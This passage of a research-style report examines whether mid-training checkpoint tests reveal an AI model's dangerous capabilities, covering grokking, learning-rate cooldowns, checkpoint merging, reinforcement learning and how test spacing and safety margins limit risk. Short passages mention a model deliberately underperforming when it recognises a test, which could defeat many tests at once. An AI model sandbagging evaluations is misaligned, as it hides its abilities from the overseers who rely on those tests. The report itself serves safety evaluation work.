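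Li and colleagues also propose a way to monitor generalisation that needs little computation. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. As training continued, similar texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts. Two measures of this correlated with test accuracy in all four subjects, with coefficients of at least 0.92 in absolute value. But any two quantities that change steadily over one run will be strongly correlated. The calculation also used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so it can't show whether the measures could have predicted that rise.

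In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise Li and colleagues for fine-tuning the checkpoints and for not separating seen from unseen examples. The fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the pattern came from pretraining. Muckatira and colleagues tested much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on the grammar test BLiMP. Each question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The mushroom went bad" and "The mushroom gone bad". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

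For each question, the researchers checked whether the key phrase, here "the mushroom went" or "the mushroom gone", appeared word for word in the first 2,000 steps of training text. They then compared when the model reached 80% accuracy on questions with seen phrases and on those with unseen phrases. The table gives the delay between the two, in training steps, for three seeds of the 60-million-parameter model.

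| Type of grammar question | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300 | 900 | Not reached by step 2,000 |
| Irregular past participles | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Sentences beginning with "There" | 500 | 400 | 400 |

These delays are much shorter than those in arithmetic. In the median run, accuracy on unseen past participles took about 1,000 steps to reach 80%, roughly twice as long as accuracy on seen ones. In Power and colleagues' network, the ratio was close to a thousand. The longest delay in the table, 900 steps, corresponds to about 90 million tokens, a very small part of a modern pretraining run. A continuous measure of the models' preference for correct sentences generally rose over the same steps as accuracy,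 so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the improvement.

The seeds differ more here than in most of Kataria's runs, though this is partly due to the 80% threshold. On the second set of subject and verb questions, average accuracy on unseen phrases peaked at 80.8%, so a slightly weaker run would never have reached the threshold.

Muckatira and colleagues found that 1,000 random divisions of the questions rarely produced delays as long as those they observed, except on the set with no delay. However, phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner anyway. The delay may therefore reflect easier questions as well as memorised phrases. The researchers also dropped four sets on which accuracy for unseen phrases had not reached 80% by step 2,000, which could hide longer delays. On one of these sets, that accuracy peaked at 53.6%, little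 better than guessing.

### Training on most data only once

The main argument against expecting long delays in pretraining is that a language model is trained on most of its text about once. Kataria's networks processed every training example at every step, so a delay of 100,000 steps meant 100,000 passes through the same data. In language model pretraining, each batch is mostly new text, which memorised passages rarely help to predict. The training loss is therefore close to a measure of performance on unseen text, and it can't stay near zero while the model fails on such text.

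This argument is strong for the model as a whole but weaker for narrow subjects. Web text contains many duplicates, and developers may repeat scarce, high-quality data on purpose. If a model saw the same few hundred descriptions of software attacks many times, it could memorise them long before it learned to plan a new attack. The average loss would hardly show the difference, because those descriptions would be a small part of the text.

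A late jump can also occur without memorisation, as the plateaus in Baherwani and colleagues' linear-map task show. A tester who looked only at a capability score would see the same flat line with or without memorisation. But on a plateau without memorisation, the loss on the task is also high, so a developer who measured it separately would at least know that the model hadn't learned the task. In grokking, the training loss on the task is already close to zero, which would falsely reassure the developer.

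Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could recreate the conditions for grokking, because both often reuse a limited set of examples or tasks many times. A model could learn answers or shortcuts that work on the training tasks, then find a general method much later. This possibility is inferred from the mechanism and is not an experimental finding. Reinforcement learning also differs from the arithmetic experiments, since the model writes new attempts each time and can't just copy a stored solution from the data. Abrupt gains during reinforcement learning aren't necessarily grokking, because the scores on practised and new tasks may rise together.

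Weight decay may also act too slowly in these later stages. If Truong and colleagues' law applied with the same constants as before, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are plausible for pretraining, would give a delay of about 100,000 steps. That would fit within a long run. Lowering the learning rate to 0.000001, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, would increase the delay to about 30 million steps, far longer than reinforcement learning normally lasts. The constants come from one-layer transformers doing arithmetic, so these figures only illustrate how strongly the delay depends on the learning rate. They suggest that grokking driven by weight decay is unlikely to finish during reinforcement learning, though a model could still generalise late for other reasons.

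An experiment could settle much of this without a frontier-sized model. Researchers would train a language model with a few billion parameters on ordinary text plus examples of a new skill, holding back some examples of equal difficulty and word frequency. Some runs would see each training example once, and others would see it ten, a hundred or a thousand times. They would test closely spaced checkpoints on both the training and held-back examples, use several seeds for each condition, and repeat some runs without weight decay. They would then repeat the experiment using reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks.

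If the delay between learning practised examples and solving new ones grew from hundreds of steps to tens of thousands with repetition, and new examples were never solved without weight decay, large models would be grokking in the same sense as the small ones. Developers would then need to keep testing long after a model had mastered its training tasks. If the delay stayed shorter than the usual interval between tests even after a thousand repetitions, grokking would add little to the risk that a checkpoint test misses a capability. Long delays might also occur only for skills with few examples, in which case developers would need to know how often their training data repeats examples on each dangerous subject.

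## Does an intermediate checkpoint show what the finished model can do?

A checkpoint from the middle of training could mislead a tester about the finished model even if every run of a recipe were identical. The checkpoint has had less training, and its scores may also understate what it has learned, because developers usually lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, which raises scores quickly. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then add abilities or make existing ones usable. Some abilities also fade before training ends, so a finished model can be worse at a task than one of its checkpoints.

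### The final drop in the learning rate

While the learning rate is high, each batch of text moves the weights a long way, partly in directions that help only with that batch. Lowering the rate reduces this noise, and the loss falls sharply.

Many older language models used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate slowly over the whole run, typically to a tenth of its peak. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, compared it with a constant rate followed by a short "cooldown". The two schedules gave a model with 210 million parameters almost the same final loss. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown over the last 10,000 was enough to match cosine.

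Checkpoints from before the cooldown or from the middle of a cosine schedule understate what the finished model can do. In a model with 1 billion parameters, scores on some benchmarks, but not others, rose when the cooldown began. A tester who saw only the scores could mistake such a rise for the sudden emergence of a skill, when its timing depended on when the developer started the cooldown. Hägele and colleagues also found that the loss fell smoothly along a straight line from the weights before the cooldown to the weights after it, which suggests that the better weights were already nearby before the cooldown.

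### Merging checkpoints to estimate the finished weights

A developer can find out how good a checkpoint would be after a cooldown by copying it and running the cooldown on the copy. A cheaper method is to average the weights of several recent checkpoints, which is known as merging. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explained why the two give similar results. Let θ₀ be a checkpoint, and let *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ be the changes that training makes to its weights before each of the next three checkpoints. The average of all four is

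θ₀ + ¾*u*₁ + ½*u*₂ + ¼*u*₃.

The latest changes have the least effect, much as if the learning rate had been falling steadily. The comparison is only approximate, because training at a lower rate would have produced different changes.

Tian and colleagues tested it on a model with 16 billion parameters. At five points between 2 and 10 trillion training tokens, they compared a real 100-billion-token cooldown with a merge of four checkpoints, and the scores stayed close. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, reports similar results for models with up to 200 billion parameters. The table shows how much merging raised some scores in the two papers.

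| Model size (total parameters) | Test | Single checkpoint | Merged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion (Tian and colleagues) | Average of many benchmarks | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| 13 billion (ByteDance) | HumanEval, short programs | 31.1 | 36.6 |
| 100 billion (ByteDance) | HumanEval, short programs | 54.3 | 61.6 |

A gap of a few points can matter more on long tasks. If a task required five independent steps, each as hard as a typical HumanEval problem, the larger ByteDance model would complete it 4.7% of the time before merging and 8.9% after.

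NVIDIA used merging to follow a whole training run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens and repeatedly merging its recent checkpoints over three different spans. Until the learning rate began to fall, the best of the three merges beat the latest single checkpoint by 2 to 4 points, averaged over 12 benchmarks. Picking the best of three exaggerates the gap slightly. The gap almost disappeared over the last 5 trillion tokens, as the learning rate fell. NVIDIA estimates that test cooldowns for a run like this could have required about 4 trillion tokens of extra training, or 16% of the pretraining compute.

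The base model that NVIDIA took into later training was a merge of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens of training, so a tester who had examined every saved checkpoint would still not have tested the merged weights.

Merging works badly early in a run, when the weights are changing quickly. At 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's merges of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored lower than the unmerged model. Merging also can't show what a model will learn from data it hasn't seen yet. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality text when it began lowering the learning rate, so merges of earlier checkpoints could reproduce only the effect of the lower rate.

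Findings differ on whether merging fully replaces a cooldown. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging closed only part of the gap in loss. Tian and colleagues' merged model also had a slightly higher loss than the model with a real cooldown (0.697 against 0.675), but it scored 1.3 points higher on benchmarks. The benchmark comparison is more relevant to testing for dangerous capabilities, though these benchmarks cover knowledge, language, maths and short programs, not long tasks like breaking into a network.

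### Fine-tuning a checkpoint to forecast a skill

A checkpoint that fails a test might pass after a little training on similar tasks. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this effect to forecast when later models would pass without that training.

They worked with saved checkpoints from OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. When they gave the models only a few examples in the prompt, accuracy stayed near chance until the pretraining loss had fallen far enough. Fine-tuned models improved over chance at a higher loss, which means earlier in training, and more fine-tuning examples moved this point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described accuracy as

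*A* × max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the accuracy before the skill appears and *A* is how fast accuracy then rises. *E*(*D*) is the loss at which the skill appears in a model fine-tuned on *D* examples. They modelled it as

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)ᵅ + *C*,

with *k*, α and *C* fitted to the data. To predict when the skill would appear without fine-tuning, they reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

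They fitted the formula only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which still scored near chance when prompted. They then checked it against the two larger models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the skill appeared. They also removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. The last column below is a further calculation that assumes the same ratios would hold within a single run.

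| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute | Earliest point from which it would cover the rest of a run |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 23% of the way through |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times | 26% |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 53% |

This fine-tuning method is the most useful of the forecasting methods for a skill that no checkpoint has yet shown, because it doesn't require a known precursor or a model that already has the skill. Some of the most informative fine-tuning sets contained only a few hundred examples, which a developer could plausibly collect for a dangerous task.

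But a tolerance of 0.1 nats can be generous. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the skill would appear at around 325 billion parameters, when the loss had fallen by about another 0.15 nats. An error of 0.1 nats on that curve would change the predicted size by more than a factor of two. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed, between two that succeeded.

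Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning brings a skill forward. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have made later, or it may bring out something the model can already do. The second possibility is a safety concern because anyone who stole the checkpoint's weights could use the capability after a small amount of fine-tuning. The researchers also expect their method to work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, as many dangerous tasks require.

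### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model's progress depends on how often it already succeeds. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model made 16 attempts at each maths problem. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, because no attempt was better than the others.

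Suppose a model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts at a type of problem. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1.6%, so nearly all its practice is wasted. That chance rises to 15% at a success rate of 1% and to 81% at 10%, so learning speeds up as the model improves. Two pretraining checkpoints with success rates of 0.1% and 1% could easily both score zero in a test of 50 attempts, but the second would get useful practice about nine times as often.

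Models sometimes improve suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters had very little success for a long period and then improved abruptly, both at building small programs for a puzzle and at simulating bouncing balls in code. The same happened when a model with 14 billion parameters learned another version of the puzzle. The paper argues that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures as well as improve existing ones. Despite the title, these jumps differ from the grokking that Power and colleagues observed, because the score on the training problems was also flat beforehand.

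*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of such jumps for models trained on tasks of several lengths at once. If the next length is much harder than the last, the model gets almost no reward on it for a long time. But training on the shorter tasks keeps strengthening the internal features that both lengths need, even after scores on the shorter tasks stop improving. Once the model begins to succeed at the longer task, its score rises within a few rounds of training. If the theory is right, a tester might be able to predict the jump by measuring very low success rates, as Hu and colleagues' PassUntil method does.

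Average scores over many problems are easier to forecast. Khatri and colleagues described them with an S-shaped curve,

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ),

where *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after reinforcement learning with compute *C*. *R*₀ is the share at the start, *A* is the eventual ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain and *B* is the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the score up to 100,000. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

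The formula also shows that an early test may reveal little. With *B* = 2, close to the value they found for their best recipe, a model has made only 6% of its eventual gain at a quarter of *C*ₘ, 20% at half, and 80% at twice *C*ₘ. They generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the curve less stable, so the method is least informative about when a new ability first appears.

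*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler one, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their forecasts for maths were reliable for up to twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were less accurate. The simpler curve has no ceiling, so the two curves can be nearly identical across the checkpoints so far but give different forecasts for a much longer run.

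### Do runs of reinforcement learning repeat each other?

Researchers have begun to repeat this stage with different seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers programming, *MLToolBench* (2026) covers machine-learning development, and *SD-Search* (2026) covers question answering with a search tool.

| Paper | Model size | Number of runs | Standard deviation of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
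| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 | Up to 0.5 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 | About 0.7 to 1 point |
| *MLToolBench* | 35 billion | 3 | 1 point |
| *SD-Search* | 3 billion | 5 | 0.8 points |

Khatri and colleagues found a somewhat larger margin across three runs, about 2 points either way for the ceiling in their formula. A change to the recipe could move the ceiling more. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of their recipe.

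These results support the view that repeated runs turn out mostly alike, but only for average scores at the end of training. They don't show whether individual skills appeared at the same time in each run. The runs also usually start from the same pretrained model, so the results don't capture differences that arise during pretraining.

Single tasks can vary much more. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that click on screen elements, runs fell into two groups on the hardest task, with about 40% scoring around 0.09 and 60% around 0.80. The evidence for this split is suggestive at best, since it rests on ten seeds and the dip test gave *p* = 0.07. When a further experiment varied the training seed and the batch of examples separately, the seed alone explained at most 10% of the variance. A developer who repeated such a run with a new seed but the same examples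 could therefore badly underestimate how much the results could vary.

Fine-tuning results can also vary a great deal between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed. The differences in accuracy between these runs were larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or recipe. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length.

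Some apparent differences between checkpoints come from the test itself. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that determines how a model samples its answers. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points, and the variation was largest on two maths competitions with 30 and 40 questions. The paper also found that many reported gains from reinforcement learning in small models were no larger than this noise.

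Noise of this size could hide the whole effect of a cooldown. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the difference between two such checkpoints has a standard deviation of about 12. Averaging ten attempts at the test for each checkpoint, which Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend as a minimum, reduces the 12 points to about 4. One model's score on the 30-question test also varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so testers should test all of a run's checkpoints on the same hardware with the same settings.

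### Abilities that fade

Training can also weaken a skill. Howe found that the smallest of the Pythia models examined, with 70 million parameters, partly lost its induction heads. The best head's score for finding the right place in the text fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, about step 32,000 of 143,000. The model may have copied less well, or spread the copying over several heads.

*Training, learning and inference* (Wang, 2026) likewise describes abilities that formed, declined and sometimes recovered in 13 runs of a small language model. Such losses aren't universal, since Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that their Pythia models kept the tested skills.

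Further training on one subject can weaken another. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents were in charge of improving a 4-billion-parameter model. With Claude Code as the agent, the model's average coding score over three seeds rose from 65.0 to 70.5, but its maths score fell from 65.3 to 58.7. A tester who looked only at the final checkpoint would have underestimated how good the model had been at maths. A model can also lose a skill late in a reinforcement learning run. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to solve one puzzle, but its performance on that puzzle eventually collapsed.

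For a safety test, the best checkpoint can matter as much as the last one, because the developer may have used an earlier checkpoint internally and a thief could steal any saved copy. But taking the highest score exaggerates the model's ability. If ten equally good checkpoints each have a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average. Testers can correct for this by retesting the top checkpoint with new attempts.

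A falling score doesn't prove that a skill is gone. The model may have learned to refuse the request, or it may be doing badly on purpose because it recognises the test. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for both, and to investigate if a model does unexpectedly badly on early-warning tests. Fine-tuning on a few similar tasks could help show whether the skill is hidden or lost, because a hidden skill would probably return much faster than the model first learned it.

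### Testing snapshots in practice

Anthropic's biology tests, described earlier, show why developers may need to test more than one version of a model. The release candidate had more training than the "helpful-only" snapshot but was more likely to refuse. Testing either one might not show the most that the finished model could do for someone who removed its refusals. To measure that, a tester would have to train the refusals out of the release candidate without damaging its other abilities.

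Comparisons between models have a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing models at similar stages of development, with the same prompting methods. If a tester compared a new model before its cooldown with an older model that had finished its own, a gap of several points could come from the learning rate alone. The new model could look safer than its predecessor, then surpass it in capability a few weeks later.

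According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons can be finished within days, but a closer assessment of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. If reinforcement learning continues in the meantime, the results apply to an earlier version of the model, and they could be badly out of date after a sudden gain. Some developers have therefore begun to track quick indicators on a live dashboard, although this isn't yet established practice. Others are exploring partial credit for difficult tasks, which could reveal progress before a model completes one.

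### Rehearsing the rest of training

A mid-run test would better represent the finished model if the developer first put a copy of the checkpoint through a shortened version of the remaining training. The developer would merge the copy with neighbouring checkpoints or give it a real cooldown, preferably on the higher-quality text planned for the end of the run, and then apply the planned fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning. Finally, testers would fine-tune the copy on examples of the dangerous task and give it the tools and number of attempts that a determined attacker would have.

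Reinforcement learning would probably be the hardest part of the rehearsal to shorten. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At that ratio, a full rehearsal at three checkpoints would add about 11% to the compute used for pretraining. But developers now use much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. A rehearsal that is too short may stop while the model is still on a plateau, so testers would learn little from a score of zero unless they also measured very rare successes.

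Developers could check the procedure on a model they have already finished by rehearsing the rest of training from its saved checkpoints and comparing the results with what the finished model could do. If the rehearsals fell short by a similar amount on every task, developers could allow for that gap in the next run, with some extra for differences between seeds. If some skills were absent from every rehearsal but reliable in the finished model, no fixed allowance would be enough, and a low score halfway through the next run would be evidence only about that checkpoint.

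## How much protection does a testing schedule give?

A test covers one checkpoint, so the protection a schedule gives depends on how much a model can change before the next test. It also depends on how much runs of the same recipe differ and how often a test misses an ability the model already has. Researchers have measured some of these quantities in small models, but they are largely unknown for frontier models, so the calculations have to use results from small models or invented values.

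### Spacing tests within a run

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute. If a developer applies that rule within one run and does the last test on the finished model, the previous test comes 25% of the way through, assuming every step takes the same compute. The gap between those two tests is three-quarters of the run, or about 68 days in a hypothetical 90-day run. A skill that is equally likely to emerge on any day of the gap would go undetected for 34 days on average.

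A precursor doesn't help much at this spacing. In Howe's small models, copying typically emerged at 1.19 times the step at which its precursor set off the alarm. A tester is sure to see such a precursor in time only if each test comes at most 1.19 times as far into the run as the one before. When tests are a factor *g* apart, getting from 1% of a run to 100% takes

ln(100) / ln(*g*)

intervals, rounded up. That is 4 intervals under the fourfold rule and 27 at a factor of 1.19. With fourfold spacing, a test would fall between the precursor and the skill only about 13% of the time (ln 1.19 / ln 4), if the skill is equally likely to emerge anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale. Testing at every doubling would raise this to 25%.

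The factor of 1.19 is also a median. In Howe's 80 runs, the alarm came between 74% and 90% of the way to emergence, so the shortest lead was a factor of about 1.11. Guaranteeing a test within that lead would take 45 intervals.

Spacing tests at equal ratios puts half of the 27 intervals between 1% and 10% of the run, when a dangerous skill is unlikely to emerge. Even spacing needs fewer tests. Twenty tests, one every 4.5 days of the 90-day run, would catch a precursor with a 1.19 lead for any skill that emerges after about 31% of the run.

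The tests also have to finish before the skill emerges. If a skill emerges on day 60, the first warning sign would appear around day 50, leaving about 10 days for testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a thorough assessment of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. A 14-day assessment would finish in time only if the skill emerged after about day 88. Testers would therefore have to look for precursors with quick automated tests, and the developer might have to pause the run for a thorough assessment. Testers would also need to know which precursor to look for.

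### Forecasting the next run from the last one

A developer who uses the last run to predict the next needs to know how likely the skill is to arrive much sooner. Suppose both runs use the same recipe, and the natural logarithm of the emergence time follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. (If *s* is 0.5, about two-thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.65 of the median.) The chance that the next run gains the skill more than *m* times sooner than the last one did is

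Φ(−ln *m* / (*s*√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The √2 appears because both runs vary.

| Spread, *s* | Where it comes from | More than 2 times sooner | More than 4 times sooner | More than 6 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Howe, copying | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.18 | Kataria, modular arithmetic near the boundary of grokking | 0.3% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
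| 0.28 | Ootani, addition modulo 10 | 4% | 0.02% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | Invented | 16% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.62 | Kataria, the most variable setting | 21% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 | Invented | 31% | 16% | 10% |

The values of *s* from experiments are rough. Howe's slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. In a sample of 30 from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values are typically about 4.1 standard deviations apart, so *s* is about ln(1.31)/4.1, or 0.07. The same method gives 0.28 for Ootani's ten runs. Kataria reports standard deviations as a percentage of the mean, with a median of 8%. When the percentage is small, it is almost the same as *s*. The 0.62 comes from the one setting with a standard deviation of 68%.

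By most of these figures, variation between seeds alone would almost never exceed a fourfold margin. But the figures are mostly for skills that nearly every run learned. On the hardest circuits in Dong's experiments, waiting times were roughly exponentially distributed. If two independent waits follow the same exponential distribution, the chance that the second is more than *m* times shorter than the first is 1/(*m* + 1), which is 20% for a factor of four and 14% for a factor of six. A dangerous skill in a frontier model could follow either pattern.

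A few repeated runs wouldn't be enough to estimate *s* reliably. A developer who measured *s* as 0.18 from three runs couldn't rule out a true value of about 1.1, at which a fourfold surprise happens nearly one time in five.

When a skill is easy to learn, a change of recipe is a bigger problem than a change of seed. Kataria's formula was typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 for settings left out of the fit. If those errors also follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, their spread is about 0.6, roughly seven times the usual spread between seeds. Generalisation would then come in less than a quarter of the predicted time about 1% of the time. A developer who had no formula and reused the date from the old recipe could do much worse. Doubling the share of sums in the training data made generalisation come about 4.1 times sooner, which would use up a fourfold margin even if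 seeds made no difference.

### Skills that some runs never gain

A spread of emergence times can't describe a run that never gains the skill, as happened with some of the smaller Pythia models in Baherwani and colleagues' study. The earlier calculation for a string of failed test attempts also works for whole runs. If *k* independent runs all lack a skill, the highest probability of gaining it that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

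*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

The limit is 95% for one run, so a single run without the skill is compatible with a recipe that nearly always produces it. The limit falls to 26% after ten runs and to 5% after 59.

These figures are upper limits, so a best guess would be lower. A tester who began by considering every value of *p* equally likely would put the chance that the next run gains the skill at 1/(*k* + 2). That is 33% after one run without the skill and 8% after ten, which is still high for a skill that could cause severe harm.

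Such a limit is easy to misread, as one of Baherwani and colleagues' smaller experiments shows. They trained four models with 160 million parameters on web text for 5,000 steps, and none learned to continue a repeated sequence. Four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, but only for runs that stop at step 5,000. All ten Pythia models of that size could do the task by step 143,000. The researchers suspect that the different text used to train the Pythia models explains their success, but those models also trained for almost 29 times as long.

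A limit estimated from failed runs also applies only to the recipe that produced them. Larger Pythia models gained skills more often, so even 59 failures by a small model don't rule out success by a large one. A success is more informative because a single run with the skill proves that the recipe can produce it.

### Missed detections

A test can also miss a skill the model has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, two tests both miss it 4% of the time, and three all miss it 0.8% of the time. But tests often fail for a shared reason, such as a prompting method that doesn't bring out the skill. Suppose a shared cause makes every test fail in 10% of cases, and the remaining misses are independent. One test still misses the model 20% of the time, but two both miss it about 11% of the time, and ten all miss it about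 10% of the time.

Correlated errors also make closely spaced tests less protective. Tests spaced a factor of 1.19 apart guarantee only one test between the precursor and the skill, so with a 20% miss rate the developer could miss up to a fifth of the warnings. Guaranteeing two tests would take 53 intervals and reduce that maximum to 4% if the misses were independent, but only to 11% with the shared cause. At that point, a different kind of test would help more than another of the same kind.

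A model that deliberately underperforms could defeat many tests at once. For this case, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored.

Some tests recognise an ability only when the model is well past the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this mathematically. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and take the highest level that any test finds as the estimate of the model's ability. The estimate can be too low but never too high. If the model's true level is *y* and the threshold is *y*\*, the chance of noticing that it has crossed is

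1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*,

where *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. If *r* is constant, this is 1 − e^(−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)). The chance is zero at the threshold itself and grows as the model moves beyond it. On average, the estimate lags behind the true level by about 1/*r*.

This lag uses up part of a safety margin. One unit of ability is the gain from doubling effective compute, and *y*\* is the level that should trigger the alarm. The tests have a 95% chance of detecting the model once it is 3/*r* doublings past that level. If repeating the same tests adds no new information, the margin has to cover this lag multiplied by the growth between two tests. The sensitivities in the table are invented.

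| Chance of noticing a model one doubling past the alarm level | Growth in compute before detection is 95% likely | Margin needed with tests 4 times apart | Margin needed with tests 1.19 times apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (perfect tests) | None | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| 95% | 2 times | 8 times | 2.4 times |
| 86% | 2.8 times | 11 times | 3.4 times |
| 63% | 8 times | 32 times | 9.5 times |

Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have been large enough for fourfold spacing only if the tests were nearly perfect. With closer spacing, it could have been large enough for moderately good tests but not for poor ones. Better tests and more frequent tests can therefore partly substitute for each other.

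Bova and colleagues also consider a gap in the range of tests, where *r* is zero. While a model passes through the gap, the estimate doesn't change, so the error grows by the full amount of any real progress. They recommend splitting effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe abilities, so that no gap becomes too wide. They caution that *r* is usually hard to measure accurately, and that competition between developers can discourage investment in tests or stop developers from acting on the results.

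Sensitivity may already be falling for some abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. If so, a schedule that was safe for last year's models could give less protection this year, even with the same spacing and margin.

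### Comparing the remedies

Developers can respond in several ways, which differ in cost and in the question they help to answer.

| Remedy | Question it helps to answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent tests | Does this checkpoint have the skill? With a known precursor, will this run gain it soon? | Days for automated tests, up to two weeks for a thorough assessment |
| Light automated tests, with a full test after an alarm | Does this checkpoint have the skill? | Full tests after false alarms |
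| A fleet of small repeated runs | How often, and when, will the next run gain it? | Ten runs at 1% of the main run's compute add 10% |
| A wider margin | None, but it leaves more room for error about the rest of this run | Earlier safeguards or slower development |
| Limits on internal use until tests are complete | None, but they reduce the harm from a wrong answer | Lost use by staff, plus monitoring |

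More frequent tests are practical only if most are automated. Twenty-seven assessments of two weeks each would take 54 weeks, but the training run lasts only 13. The Frontier Model Forum describes options that take less work. Testers can begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the score comes close to a level of concern. During training, they can also track how well the model predicts scientific or technical text, which gives a continuous measure before ordinary benchmarks become informative. The most demanding tests are trials in which novices attempt a simulated attack with and without a model's help. The Forum calls these "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically instead of for each release.

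When a light test decides whether to run a full one, a model has to trigger both before the developer acts. If the light test catches 80% of dangerous models and the full one catches 95% of those, together they catch 76%. This is another reason to run some full tests on fixed dates. Similarly, OpenAI's framework includes periodic "deeper dives" to check that its automated tests are valid.

False alarms in the light tests add work by triggering needless full assessments. If each of 20 light tests has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless full assessment during the run is 18%. At 5% per test, it is 64%.

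Repeated small runs are the only remedy in the table that directly measures differences between seeds. Ten full-sized runs would take ten times as much compute as one, but 59 runs that each use a thousandth of that compute would add only about 6%. However, small runs may never gain the skill, or may gain it at quite different times from a large run, so they can't certify that a frontier model will lack it. They are most useful for studying skills that small models can learn, and for checking how far a planned change to the training recipe shifts when a skill emerges.

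A wider margin doesn't require forecasting the date, but it forces the developer to act sooner. Anthropic's policy gives an example of normal progress in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, widening a margin from sixfold to 11-fold brings the alarm forward by about three and a half months, and widening it to 32-fold does so by nine. The limits on loss that Kaplan discusses would work similarly, since developers would commit to them in advance.

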